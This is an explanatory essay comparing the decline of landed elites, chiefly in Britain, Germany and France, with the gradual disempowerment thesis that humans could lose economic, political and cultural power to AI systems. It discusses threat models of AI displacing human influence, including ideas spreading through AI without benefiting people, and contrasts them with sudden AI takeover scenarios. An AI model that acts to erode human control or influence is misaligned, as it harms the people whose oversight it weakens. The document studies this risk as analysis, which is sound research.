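# How landed elites lost power, and what it suggests about gradual human disempowerment by AI

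## What is the comparison between landed elites and humanity?

A landed elite is a small group of families whose wealth and political position depend on owning large amounts of land. For centuries these families governed most of Europe and much of the rest of the world, often by right of birth, and lived on rent from the people who farmed their estates. Between about 1800 and 1950, most of them lost power, in some countries to elected governments and in others to revolutionaries or occupying armies.

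Since 2025, some researchers who study the dangers of AI have treated the decline of landed elites as a possible precedent. They fear that people could gradually lose economic and political power to AI systems, much as landowners lost it to industrialists and voters. In this comparison, humanity is in the landowners' position, owning nearly everything at the start while a new source of wealth emerges.

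### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment*, the 2025 paper by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues that gave this fear its name, describes humans losing influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in many small steps, with no sudden takeover. In most earlier accounts of AI catastrophe, AI systems seized control quickly, as the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) notes in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of the gradual scenarios.

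The argument starts from how much economies, governments and cultures depend on people. They produce results that people can mostly live with, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without human work and thought. If AI systems can do that work and thinking, these systems will no longer depend on people, and people's influence over them may weaken as a result.

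Employers pay wages because they need workers, and firms then make what people with wages want. Economists usually answer talk of permanent unemployment by saying that even someone who is worse at every task can still find profitable work at some wage. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, responded to this argument in an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, published in January 2026. He said that employing a person has drawbacks beyond the wage. Employers do not want 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and adults may come to seem similarly slow and unreliable compared with machines. A hospital that put a person in charge of surgery might be endangering its patients. Employers' affection for human workers would not save those jobs, because competitors who did not share it would do better.

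States are a similar case. Duvenaud thinks Western governments have treated their citizens well for the last two or three hundred years because giving people freedom and secure property was the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. Governments also need soldiers, who can refuse orders. Someone who declares himself president over the radio today has to win over many armed people, but he wouldn't have to if he controlled a robot army.

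The cultural part of the argument is the hardest to state precisely. Groups whose customs did them serious harm used to shrink or lose out to their neighbours. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex. He thinks this check on harmful customs is already weak in a rich and connected world. AI systems that write, give advice and talk to one another could weaken it further, since ideas could then spread without benefiting the people who hold them.

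Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the losses reinforce one another. People with no wages have less influence over their government, and a government that does not need them has less reason to protect what they own.

This could all happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. Duvenaud thinks that even good alignment, meaning that AI systems do what the people they serve want, might still not be enough to prevent it. He gives the example of clickbait, which viewers regret watching and producers knowingly make. Giving each of them a perfectly obedient AI would not change what attracts views. He grants that aligned AIs could warn people of trouble and help them act together, which he calls the biggest reason for hope. He also admits that he has no decisive account of why people who own a machine economy would stop receiving an income from it.

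### How landowners entered the debate

Duvenaud uses the English aristocracy on the eve of the Industrial Revolution to answer the objection that if people own the machines, the profits should keep them powerful. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections, mostly knew the entrepreneurs and could see what was happening. Yet "somehow there ends up being this giant new source of wealth created", and they mostly had no part in it. As far as he understands the history, they ended up a little poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer.

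Earlier writers had also used the history of landed elites to discuss human disempowerment by AI. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (Beren Millidge, 2025) supports its title's claim with the example of the feudal aristocracy. Matthew Barnett, who holds that aristocrats were individuals rather than a class with a single will, used the same history to argue against Kulveit and colleagues on the day they posted their paper.

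The puzzle is also older than the AI debate. The economics article *Social class and the spirit of capitalism* argues that standard theories of wealth inequality cannot explain why British aristocrats, who had more money and better schooling than anyone else, did not benefit most from industrialisation. Duvenaud's "somehow" is therefore a fair description of an open question in economic history.

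In May 2025 Raymond Douglas, another of the paper's co-authors, published a list of research projects that he wanted someone to take on. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Douglas, 2025) suggests studying several historical episodes, including the fall of the aristocracy, "especially fairly bloodless cases like the UK". Douglas wanted to know how and why each shift happened as it did, and how power moved across several parts of society at once. His preference for bloodless cases makes sense because gradual disempowerment describes a loss of power without a war.

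Japan was also on the list. In the Meiji Restoration of 1868, a new government ruling in the emperor's name replaced the Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who had governed for two and a half centuries. Within a decade it had abolished the privileges of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class to which most of its leaders belonged. Since members of this elite dismantled it themselves, their reasons matter a good deal.

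### Who the landowners were, and what they could lose

Around 1850, a few thousand families owned over half of Britain's farmland, according to a world history textbook from Macmillan. They leased most of it to tenant farmers, who hired labourers to work it. Families like these are the landed elite. A noble title is a poor guide to membership, because many nobles in Poland and Hungary had hardly any land and some of England's largest landowners had no title.

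Such families had two kinds of power. Formal power comes from the law, through things like a seat in parliament, a veto or a vote that counts for more than other people's. Informal power comes from wealth, organisation, social position or control of force. Each can exist without the other. A landlord with no seat in parliament could still influence his tenants' votes as long as they had to vote in public. A bill needs the British monarch's approval to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. Anyone who expects humans to stay in charge because they will be the legal owners and voters is relying on formal power.

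A second distinction is between a relative loss, meaning a smaller share of total wealth or influence, and an absolute loss, meaning less than before. The Macmillan textbook describes a relative loss, in which individual British aristocrats suffered little materially from industrialisation but declined as a class because urban wealth grew around them. *The Breakdown of the English Society of Orders* (Ebert, Heldring, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) found that noble and gentry titles explained much less of the variation in people's wealth in England after the Industrial Revolution than before it, especially in the areas it changed most. That result is consistent with a relative loss, because other people could have caught up without any lord becoming poorer. Duvenaud's impression of an absolute loss is a stronger claim and needs separate evidence.

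The distinction between relative and absolute loss also applies to the AI scenario. Duvenaud expects the early stages to be pleasant for most people, with cheap goods and perhaps a luxury apartment each, while the machine economy grows far larger than the human one. He thinks the danger comes later, when land or energy becomes scarce again and people have to compete with machines for it. On this account, people don't mind the relative loss at first, and by the time it becomes absolute they can no longer prevent it.

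### Three explanations and a fourth possibility

One explanation of the landowners' fall is collective action failure, in which a group fails to get something all its members want, because each gains by leaving the work to others or because they cannot agree on a plan. Suppose that 1,000 landowners will each lose £10,000 if a reform passes. Each landowner who fights it spends £100 and raises the chance of defeating it by 0.1 percentage points. If all of them fight, they win, and each is £9,900 better off than under the reform. But for a single landowner, a 0.1-point better chance of saving £10,000 is worth only £10, which is less than the £100 he would spend, so none of them fights and the reform passes.

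Adaptation is another explanation for why landowners didn't organise to resist. Individual members improve their own position by moving into the new economy or accepting the new order, even if the group loses power. A landowner with coal under his fields or a growing town at their edge may want the railway that will ruin his neighbour's influence. In a collective action failure, the members want to resist together, so the landowners in the £100 example would all have signed a binding pact to do so. Landowners who were adapting would have avoided signing because they expected to do better under the new order.

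Coercion means that a group gives up power because of force or a credible threat of it. Examples include revolution, expropriation, and a government's threat to appoint enough new lords to outvote the old ones.

A fourth possibility is that the landed elite could not have kept its power whatever it did. If the new wealth came from factories, and countries that held factories back fell behind those that did not, then even a united aristocracy would have lost power, either to its own industrialists or, if it held factories back, to a foreign state.

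Jedlička's critique is a reason not to accept this too quickly. He argues that the gradual scenarios treat technology as the main force in history and include only the feedback that speeds a trend up, leaving out the organised opposition and open conflict that would slow or divert it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. His historical examples concern weapons and the internet and are meant as illustrations, so they do not show that landowners had a way out, but they do justify looking for one before concluding that there was none.

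Each account leads one to expect different things in the historical record:

| Explanation | Who gives way first? | Does the group split? | Does force or a threat come before the concession? | Do individual members gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective action failure | Those for whom resistance is costly, or who expect others to carry it | Yes, over who pays or which plan to follow, though they share an aim | Not necessarily | Rarely; most would have done better by resisting together |
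| Adaptation | Those with the best openings in the new economy | Yes, because their interests differ | No | Yes, especially those who move early |
| Coercion | Those most exposed to the threat, or everyone at once | Not necessarily; a united group can still lose | Yes | No, except by avoiding something worse |
| Unavoidable loss | No fixed order | It makes little difference; united and divided elites both fall | Either | Either |

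The claim in the last row is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened if landowners had acted differently. A single country's history can hardly confirm or refute it. The closest test is to compare elites that stayed united with elites that did not, and see whether the united ones lasted longer.

### Why the explanations overlap

Coercion and choice are hard to tell apart even with good records. *Conquered or Granted?*, an article by the political scientist Adam Przeworski (2009), examines whether poorer men won the right to vote by threatening revolution or elites gave it to them freely. If elites made the concession early enough to prevent an uprising, the records show no uprising and the concession looks generous.

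The economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, set out the elite's decision in a formal model. When a revolution seems likely to succeed, the elite can extend the vote, repress the opposition or take its chances. It prefers extending the vote to repression if

σ > (y(A) − y(D)) / (1 − β)

Here σ is what repression costs each member of the elite, and y(A) and y(D) are what a member receives in each period under autocracy and under democracy. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, measures how much a member cares about the next period compared with this one. Dividing the loss in each period by 1 − β adds it up over all future periods. Elites therefore give way when repression is expensive or when they would lose little under democracy. Their choice is calculated, but without the threat they would have kept everything, so by the definition above the concession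 is coerced.

Aidt and Jensen looked for such threats in events abroad, because a revolution in a neighbouring country can alarm a government and encourage its opponents before anything has happened at home. In Europe from 1820 to 1938, extensions of the vote tended to follow revolutionary events in other countries. Przeworski, using worldwide data, also concluded that elites extended the vote to poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats, but that extensions to women seem to have come from electoral calculation. Extensions of the vote can evidently have different causes, and their timing helps to tell those causes apart.

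Timing alone does not always show why landowners gave way, because the causes can overlap. A divided elite is easier to threaten, so coercion may succeed because of a collective action failure. Adaptation can cause this division, since a landowner who has moved half his fortune into railway shares has less land to defend. It helps to ask what landowners wanted before they were threatened, and whether those who gave way had better alternatives.

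### What each answer would mean for humanity

If landowners lost power because they failed to act together, people today could work on agreements to limit the shift to AI and on ways to check that others keep them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would find it hard to act together.

If landowners adapted by moving into business, their history is a less encouraging precedent for anyone hoping to organise resistance. People leave a pact when they do better outside it, and those enjoying cheaper goods and rising investments may not want one. How bad that is depends on whether their gains last. Landowners who moved into business brought capital with them, whereas many people who lose their jobs to AI will have little.

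If landed elites gave up power because they were coerced, the peaceful part of their decline is misleading. They would have yielded to people who could riot, strike or refuse to fight, so the thing to watch with AI would be who controls force. If humans lost power in the same way, it would look more like the sudden takeovers in older AI scenarios than a slow drift.

If the loss was unavoidable, an elite's best course was to bargain for good terms while it still had something to bargain with. Duvenaud describes a similar window for humanity. People have a great deal of influence now but coordinate badly. He expects the means of coordination to improve just as that influence shrinks, so a lot depends on whether people can coordinate well before they lose their influence.

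## How much did landed elites lose, and how fast?

Britain is a good place to measure the decline of a landed elite, because its government counted landowners just before the decline began. The 1871 census had listed only about 30,000, a number that critics of the land system emphasized. Officials then compiled the Return of Owners of Land, which described holdings in 1873 and listed nearly a million owners.

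Most of these people owned very little. Preston History, a local history website, reproduces the tables that John Bateman, a Tory unsympathetic to land reformers, made from a corrected version of the Return. In England and Wales, 400 peers and 1,288 other great landowners held 14.2 million of the 34.5 million acres, or 41%. Together with 2,529 squires, most of whom had between 1,000 and 3,000 acres, they held 54% of the land but made up fewer than one in 200 owners. About 703,000 cottagers, each with less than an acre, together held under 0.5%.

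The Return left out London and some woodland, and Bateman thought it listed at least a tenth of the owners more than once, especially those with double-barrelled names. He wrote to every large landowner asking for corrections, and found that the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. He usually assumed that a squire had 1,700 acres, so the 54% is less certain than the 41%. Ownership was even more concentrated across the whole United Kingdom, which then included Ireland. According to the historian Eric Evans, 7,000 of the United Kingdom's 32 million people owned over 80% of its land.

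F. M. L. Thompson and David Cannadine have done the most to describe what happened next. In 1963 Thompson published the standard work on nineteenth-century English landed society, which he extended into the twentieth century in a series of lectures (Daunton 2020, *Michael Thompson*). Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) covers peers as well as landed baronets and squires with well over a thousand acres. At the height of this group's position, "the fit between wealth, power and status was near perfect", according to the London Review of Books review of his book. Cannadine emphasises how completely that fit disappeared, while Thompson pays more attention to the families who kept their property.

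### Parliament and the cabinet

Cannadine estimates that landed families supplied about three-quarters of MPs in the 1860s. Landed families first lost their majority in the House of Commons in the 1885 election, which followed a large extension of the right to vote.

Landed elites remained strong in the cabinet for longer. W. L. Guttsman, in *The British Political Elite* (1963), counted the ministers who had at least one grandparent with a hereditary title. They made up 27 of 49 cabinet members from 1868 to 1886, still 49 of 101 from 1886 to 1916, but only 25 of 108 from 1916 to 1935. Titles are only a rough guide to who owned land, but the timing of the drop is clear enough.

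Lord Salisbury, who retired in 1902, was the last prime minister to govern for years from the House of Lords. The Lords lost their veto over most laws in 1911, but most hereditary peers kept their seats until 1999, and the last of them left in 2026.

Historians disagree about when the decline was complete. Many date it to 1914, but Thompson, in *F.M.L. Thompson looks at the long run of the English aristocracy*, suggested 1939 or 1940, because aristocratic manners and influence remained very powerful between the wars. On his dating, the aristocracy's informal power outlasted the Lords' veto by almost thirty years.

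### Death duties and the great land sales

Landowners began to lose their majority in the Commons while they still owned most of the land. The big land sales and heavy taxes came later.

Estate duty, a tax on what people left at death, began in 1894 with a top rate of 8%. The government raised this to 15% before the First World War and to 40% in 1919, for estates of £2 million and over. The 9th Duke of Marlborough wrote to *The Times* that the heirs of the great landowners could not carry on under such a tax. The top rate reached 80% in 1949. But the top rates applied to very few estates, and Thompson doubted that death duties were a major cause of sales by the grandest families.

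In 1921 the *Estates Gazette*, a property journal, announced that about a quarter of England and Wales had "changed hands in four years". *England Changing Hands* (2016), a conference paper, puts this at 6 to 8 million acres, which would make it the largest transfer of land since Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries. Mark Rothery's *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* gives the accepted figure as about 6 million acres, but for 1910 to 1921. The historians John Beckett and Michael Turner have questioned that figure, and Thompson published a reply.

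The number is hard to trust, because a quarter of Bateman's 34.5 million acres is 8.6 million, whereas 6 million acres is only 17%. It also matters a lot whether the land changed hands over four years or twelve. Reports from the time do not help much. In *Land Boom*, a newspaper story from 1919, a London land expert says that British land is selling at 100,000 acres a week and that the year's sales will total about £20 million. That is 5.2 million acres in a year at less than £4 an acre, far below the price of English farmland. Unless most of the land was Scottish moor, at least one of his figures must be wrong.

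The government did not track how much farmland changed hands. When an MP asked in 1928 for the total since 1920, the Minister of Agriculture replied that he had no information, according to Hansard (1928), the official record of Parliament.

The farm statistics are a better check. In 1914 farmers who owned their land worked about 11% of the farmland in England and Wales, and by 1927 they worked over a third. That fits Rothery's observation that tenants bought most of the gentry estates on the market. About a quarter of the farmland does seem to have passed from landlords to farmers, though over thirteen years rather than four. Some of the increase may come from landlords taking back farms they had let.

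### Did British landowners become poorer?

Landowners who sold land did not necessarily lose wealth, since they got money for it. Duvenaud's impression was that aristocrats ended up a little poorer in absolute terms. Their income from land fell, with the average rent per acre dropping by 29% between 1877 and 1901 as cheap imports lowered the price of grain.

Rothery looked up the wills of 250 family heads who died between 1870 and 1935. They came from 124 gentry families in Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire that each had at least £1,000 a year from land in 1873. Together the family heads left over £19 million in personal wealth, an average of about £78,000, though one left £5 and another £1.6 million. The totals for each decade held fairly steady while farming declined, and peaked at £6.4 million for those who died between 1910 and 1919. Rothery tentatively connects this peak with the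 land sales.

Rothery's evidence has some gaps. Most of a typical estate was "settled", meaning that a family trust kept it for the next generation and the current owner had only the use of it for life. Probate records left out settled property until 1926. Rothery could see both kinds of property for twelve landowners who died after that, and settled property made up 82% of the total. Personal wealth could therefore have held steady while the estate shrank, or because land had been turned into shares. The ten richest people also account for over a third of the £19 million, so the average is a poor guide to an ordinary squire's wealth. Finally, the figures are not adjusted for inflation. Prices roughly doubled during the First World War, so a total that stayed steady after 1914 could buy less.

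The dukes, at the very top of the class, did well at keeping their land. All 26 ducal estates shrank between 1877 and 1966, but only four disappeared. The evidence suggests that before the First World War, landowners' income from land fell and they suffered a large relative loss, but there is little sign that their total wealth as a group fell. An absolute loss is more likely after the war, especially for smaller landowners, but we cannot tell from these records how large it was.

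### How Britain compares with other countries

In other countries, landed elites often lost their position more quickly and in a different order. The table below uses the date when industry overtook farming in national or regional output as a rough marker for when land stopped being the main source of wealth. Economic historians reconstruct these output figures, so the dates could be wrong by a decade or more. "Formal power" covers hereditary chambers, legal privileges and voting rules that favoured the landed elite.

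| Country | Industry overtook farming | Landed elite lost its formal power | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | About 1820 | In stages, 1832–1911 | Power lasted about 90 years longer |
| France | About 1880–1900 | 1789; partly regained after 1815; lost again 1830–48 | Power went at least 30 years earlier |
| Prussia | About 1890 | 1918 | Power lasted about 30 years longer |
| Russia | About 1930 | 1917 | Power went about 10 years earlier |
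| Japan | 1920s | Feudal lords in 1871; rural landlords and peers, 1925–47 | About 50 years earlier for the lords; up to 25 years later for landlords and peers |
| American South | 1930s–1940s | 1865–67; largely regained by 1900; lost again in 1965 | About 70 years earlier, then about 20 years later |

Landed elites sometimes lost power before land lost its economic importance, so economic change alone can't explain their fall. In Britain and Prussia, the economic change came first. But French nobles lost their privileges, and Russian nobles lost everything, while their countries still lived mainly by farming. Southern planters lost their slaves, who were a large part of their wealth, while cotton was still very profitable.

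Britain is therefore the exception, because its landowners kept formal power for ninety years after the economic change. It is also the closest parallel to gradual disempowerment, in which people would lose their economic importance before their votes. Prussia is a less reassuring example of the same sequence. Its landowners kept a hereditary upper house and a voting system weighted towards the rich until 1918, then lost both within weeks of military defeat.

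The nature of formal power also varied by country. In Prussia and Russia, landowners depended heavily on posts in the monarch's army and administration. *The Landed Elite and Political Authority in Britain, ca. 1760–1850* (1990) argues that rulers in both countries recruited officials from the landed classes because they needed them, but did not want landed wealth to confer authority automatically. Such an elite was unlikely to keep its power if the monarch fell.

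### What happened to the families

A class can lose power while its members' descendants do well. To measure how well the descendants did, researchers have to start with everyone in the old elite and trace all their descendants, including those who became poor.

Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins (2015), in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858–2012*, did this with surnames. They chose rare ones, because people who share a rare surname are usually related. They sorted the names by how much their bearers had left when they died in the mid-nineteenth century, and then looked up what later bearers left. The data covers 18,869 people over five generations. Clark and Cummins describe the results with a simple model:

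x(next generation) = b × x(this generation) + e

In this equation, x is the logarithm of a family's underlying wealth relative to a typical family's, e is chance, and b measures how much of an advantage passes to the next generation. They estimate b is between 0.70 and 0.75. Studies that compare only parents and children tend to find lower values, partly because what one person leaves at death is an unreliable guide to the family's position. After five generations, the descendants of a family ten times as rich as a typical one would be about 1.5 times as rich as typical if b is 0.7, but only about 2% richer than typical if b is 0.4.

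Many of the rich surnames belonged to merchants and bankers, so this is not specifically a study of landowners. The economist Gary Solon has also argued that averaging over surname groups can overstate how much individual families pass on. Even so, the estimate allows for a good deal of decline, since a family whose advantage shrinks from ten times to one and a half times still has an advantage but has lost its great fortune.

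The American South is a harsher case, because emancipation wiped out slaveholders' wealth in slaves without compensation. In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (2021), Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson used census records to compare white Southern households that were equally wealthy in 1860 but owned different numbers of slaves. Those with more slaves had lost substantially more by 1870. Their sons had almost caught up with the sons of households with fewer slaves by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940. Ager and colleagues think marriage and connections to other elite families contributed more to this recovery than inherited skills did.

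The study measures this "recovery" against other white Southern families, who had also been through the war and many of whom had lost money too. It shows that families who lost slaves were not lastingly worse off than families who lost less, but it does not show that planters' grandsons were as far above everyone else as their grandfathers had been.

China's Communists went further, taking landlords' land and later trying to stop their children from getting ahead through education. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina et al., 2020), which combines archival records with modern census and survey data, finds that this worked for a generation. The old elite's children had little economic advantage, but the grandchildren earn about 16% more than other people and have about 11% more years of schooling. The paper attributes this to values and knowledge passed on at home, and to ties between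 relatives that survived the revolutions.

A 16% lead in income is small compared with the gap between a landlord and a tenant before 1949. The survey also leaves out landlords who were killed before they had children and families who fled abroad. Still, the Chinese result is the most surprising finding here, because the grandchildren regained some of their grandparents' advantage without inheriting any land.

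### Are the heirs of aristocrats still rich?

People who doubt that AI would leave humans worse off sometimes point out that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich. They argue that if losing power to industrialists did the nobility little harm, losing power to AI systems might not be so bad for humans either.

In 1919 the 9th Duke of Marlborough predicted ruin. Seventy years later his grandson, the 11th Duke, still lived in Blenheim Palace and owned 11,500 acres around it, according to Thompson's *English Landed Society in the Twentieth Century* (1990). That was perhaps half of what his great-grandfather had owned, but it helped make him one of the 200 richest people in Britain.

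Arguments from such cases suffer from survivorship bias, because they judge a whole group by the members who came through. Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in the eighteenth century. The families people think of today are mostly those that kept a title and a great house, disproportionately in countries without a revolution. People tend to overlook, for example, a Russian noble's descendant who drives a taxi in Paris. Some titled families were never part of the old landed elite, because British governments gave peerages to successful businessmen from the late nineteenth century onwards.

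The ducal estates avoid part of this problem because the count starts with all 26 of them in 1877. But dukes were the richest landowners in one of the safest countries. The studies of surnames, slaveholders and Chinese families cover a wider range of elites but support a weaker claim, that descendants of old elites tend to be better off than average, sometimes for several generations, though usually by much less than their ancestors were.

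Rich heirs did not necessarily keep their power. The 11th Duke was listed among the 200 richest people in Britain in 1989, more than a century after landed families lost their majority in the House of Commons.

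## Did landowners fail to act together?

British landowners had a good reason to organise in the late 1870s. Cheap imported grain was lowering the price of their tenants' crops, which reduced the rent those tenants could afford. A tariff, or tax on imports, would have supported both prices and rents. Landed families still had a majority in the House of Commons and dominated the House of Lords, yet Parliament passed no tariff. German landowners, who faced the same imports, got one in 1879.

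Perhaps British landowners all wanted a tariff, but each left the work of getting it to the others. The American economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of how this can happen.

### Olson's theory of collective action

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argued that a group with a shared interest will not necessarily act on it as a single person would, even if everyone in the group is rational and agrees about the goal.

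The trouble arises with collective goods, which benefit everyone in a group once anyone has secured them. A grain tariff is a collective good for landowners because it raises the price of all their grain, including the grain of those who did nothing to secure it. A landowner who pays for a tariff campaign therefore gets only a small part of the gain.

Suppose that a collective good is worth V to the whole group and costs C to obtain. A member whose share of the benefit is F gains F × V. He would be better off paying for the good alone, with no help from anybody, if

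F × V > C, which is the same as F > C / V

In a group of 1,000 equal members, each gets one-thousandth of the benefit, so no single member will buy the good unless its total value to the group is more than 1,000 times its cost. In a group of five, the value only has to be more than five times the cost. This is the main reason small groups organise more easily than large ones.

Another reason is that people in a small group can see what the others are doing. Olson quotes the philosopher David Hume, who observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, since each knows the project will collapse if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people would struggle to agree on a plan, and each would look for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest.

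Inequality within a group also helps it act together, because a member who gets a very large share of the benefit may find it worth contributing even when nobody else does. Olson's example is the owner of vast estates, who saves far more from a cut in property taxes than someone with a modest cottage. The smaller members then benefit without contributing, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

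The economist Mancur Olson argued that a large group in which each member is small will usually do nothing unless someone can force members to contribute or offer a separate reward that only contributors receive. But the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described villages that manage shared pastures and irrigation canals well, partly because neighbours who deal with each other for years can notice and punish cheating. British landowners married into each other's families and stayed in each other's houses, so they were in some ways more like these villagers than like a crowd of strangers.

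### What a tariff was worth to one landowner

Suppose, for illustration, that a grain tariff was worth £20 million a year to the 7,000 people who owned most of the United Kingdom's land. Shared equally, that is about £2,857 each. A landowner who spent £100 on lobbying would profit only if it raised the chance of success by more than 3.5 percentage points, because 3.5% of £2,857 is £100. One landowner's £100 is very unlikely to make that much difference.

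A magnate with fifty times the average stake would gain about £143,000 a year. For him, a rise of 0.07 percentage points would justify the same £100. If a campaign costing £100,000 a year were certain to succeed, he could pay for all of it and still gain £43,000 a year.

But he would probably spend less than the group would like. He receives only one-140th of the total benefit, so he stops spending when another pound brings in less than £140 for the group. The group would gain from any pound that brought in more than £1. For this reason, Olson expected even small groups to spend too little.

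By Olson's criteria, British landowners were still unusually well placed to act together. There were few of them, they knew one another, and some had far more land than others. Olson also argued that the first step in collective action tends to be especially hard, because a group may have to set up an organisation before it can achieve anything. The peers already had one in the House of Lords.

The Lords was more useful for blocking changes than for making them, because tariffs and other taxes had to start in the Commons. But many landowners also sat in the Commons, and an MP could vote for a tariff without spending £100 on lobbying. He might lose his seat over it, though that is a different problem from landowners leaving the work to each other.

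### The grain invasion

The fall in grain prices works as a natural experiment, an event that affects similar people differently for reasons outside their control. Steamships cut the cost of crossing the Atlantic, and after the American Civil War ended in 1865, railways connected Midwestern farms to the ports. Parliament had repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, so duties on imported grain no longer protected British landowners. British wheat imports rose more than fivefold between 1846 and 1871 and another 77% by 1901, when 95% of them came from the New World.

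*The Distributional Consequences of Trade* (Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg, 2024) studies what this did to more than 10,000 parishes in England and Wales. The price of wheat relative to pastoral products such as meat, milk and wool was about 15% lower on average in 1846–71 than in 1815–46, and it fell by a further 26% in 1871–1901.

Western England and Wales are wet and hilly, which suits grass and grazing animals, while the east is drier, flatter and better for wheat. Heblich and colleagues measured each parish's suitability for wheat from its climate and soil, because landowners could choose what to plant but not how much rain fell. They then checked whether parishes with above-average suitability fared differently from the others after cheap grain arrived, allowing for factors such as distance from coalfields and large cities.

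Before 1846, population had followed similar trends in both kinds of parish. By the end of the century, population in the wheat parishes was about 18% lower, and property values about 24% lower, than if they had kept pace with the rest. These declines are relative, so a parish could have grown and still fallen behind. The property values include buildings as well as farmland.

The economists estimated the effect on rents alone by building a model of the whole economy and lowering only the price of arable crops. Rents fell by up to 10% in the places best suited to wheat but rose by up to 10% in the places least suited to it. This was partly because farmers could switch to grazing, which needs more land per worker, and partly because labourers left the wheat districts and increased the demand for land elsewhere. Adjusted for the lower cost of living, rents rose in most parishes.

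Landlords in the west did not necessarily get richer. The 29% fall in average rents by 1901 was much larger than any in the model. The model holds the prices of meat, wool and manufactured goods constant, but most prices were falling and refrigerated ships had begun to bring foreign meat. The model also covers all land, including land in towns. A safer conclusion is that cheap grain hurt some landowners much more than others. Those who let their land to livestock farmers had less to gain from a grain tariff, which would have made animal feed more expensive.

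### Iron and rye in Germany

Landowners in Germany had fewer ways to avoid the damage. The Junkers, nobles who owned great estates east of the Elbe, grew grain on poor soil with hired labourers. *International Trade, Domestic Coalitions, and Liberty* (Gourevitch, 1977), which compares how several countries responded to the crisis, explains why the Junkers could not easily switch to milk and meat. Small owner-run farms were better at producing these, so switching might have meant breaking up the estates and losing control of their workers.

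The Junkers had traditionally supported free trade, but wheat prices dropped sharply from 1875, and within a few years they began to favor protection. They had potential allies in heavy industry, because iron and steel makers had been asking for protection since an economic slump in 1873.

German landowners wanted expensive grain and cheap manufactured goods, while industrialists wanted expensive iron and cheap food, which helped to keep wages down. Gourevitch concludes that no major group preferred high tariffs on both grain and iron. But each side would accept the other's tariff in return for its own, and Chancellor Otto von Bismarck arranged the exchange in 1879. Historians call it the marriage of iron and rye. The duty on wheat and rye rose from one mark per 100 kilograms to three in 1885 and five in 1887.

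Olson's theory helps explain why the landowners' opponents lost. Workers, shopkeepers, shippers and makers of finished goods all stood to gain from low tariffs, and together they may have been a majority of voters. But they had little else in common, and tariffs cost each of them little. Tariff supporters were fewer and cared more. Free riding, or leaving others to support a common cause, was therefore a bigger problem for consumers than for landowners.

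### The Agrarian League

In the early 1890s, Bismarck's successor, Leo von Caprivi, threatened the bargain by signing trade treaties that lowered the grain duties. In February 1893 about 10,000 people met in a Berlin brewery to found the Agrarian League, which had more than 200,000 members by the end of the year.

Only about 1% of these members were large landlords. Most were small farmers and tenants, but Junkers held the leading positions. This small elite could pay for a campaign, but it had evidently found that it also needed a mass following, because every adult man could vote in elections to the Reichstag, the national parliament.

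A mass organisation has the problem Olson described, because a peasant benefits from a tariff whether or not he joins. The League dealt with this partly by running purchasing cooperatives, which gave members an economic advantage over outsiders. It also used antisemitic propaganda to unite estate owners and peasants, who had little in common economically. Before elections it asked candidates to promise in writing to support its programme, and it backed only those who did. After most elections, up to 100 members of the Reichstag belonged to the League or had close ties to it.

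Many of these small farmers helped defend a policy that may not have been good for them. Gourevitch describes how Danish farmers instead imported cheap grain to feed their animals, while the state provided loans and help with new methods. Smaller German farmers could probably have done the same. The tariff kept them in business in the short term, and once they depended on it, they fought hard to keep it.

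Caprivi fell in 1894, and a new tariff in 1902 raised the duties again. The League deserves only part of the credit, because industrialists started the negotiations that led to the tariff. The League also failed to get the state monopoly on grain imports that it had demanded. Even very well-organised landowners could not get everything they wanted, and they depended on allies for what they did get.

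### How France got there without a Bismarck

French farmers also won protection, but more slowly. A tariff in 1881 mainly helped industry. Sugar growers got help in 1884, grain and livestock farmers in 1885 and 1887, and the Méline Tariff of 1892 covered farming and industry together. Interest groups and politicians made this bargain through elections and party votes, with no powerful chancellor to arrange it.

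France had no close equivalent of the Junkers. Its large landowners more often had other income, and its old landed elite had lost its legal privileges decades earlier. The farm vote was strong because huge numbers of people owned small farms, so the French tariff is poor evidence that a landed elite can act together. It does show that a large group can get its way despite Olson's problem if voting is enough, since voting takes each member very little effort.

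In Prussia, people who didn't own land could respond to cheap American grain by leaving for Berlin or America. *Trade Shocks, Labour Markets and Migration in the First Globalisation* (Bräuer and Kersting, 2025) found that the grain reduced employment and total income there but did not reduce income per person, because so many people moved away. Junkers could not take their estates with them, so they had a much stronger reason than labourers to fight for a tariff.

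### Why British landowners had no such alliance

British landowners were less dependent on grain. Many rented their land to dairy and livestock farmers, who sold to the growing towns and did not respond when grain growers tried to organise a campaign for tariff protection. According to Gourevitch, landowners had also invested in mining, manufacturing and trade, and had married into industrial families. A tariff that helped such a landowner's farms might harm his other investments.

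*Class Versus Industry Cleavages* (2003) argues that conflicts over trade are more likely to follow class lines where labour and capital can move easily between industries, and industry lines where they can't. Land is hard to switch from one use to another when the climate suits only one. In a dispute over grain, an owner of wheat fields in Essex and an owner of Welsh pasture were in different industries, even if they belonged to the same class and sat in the same chamber.

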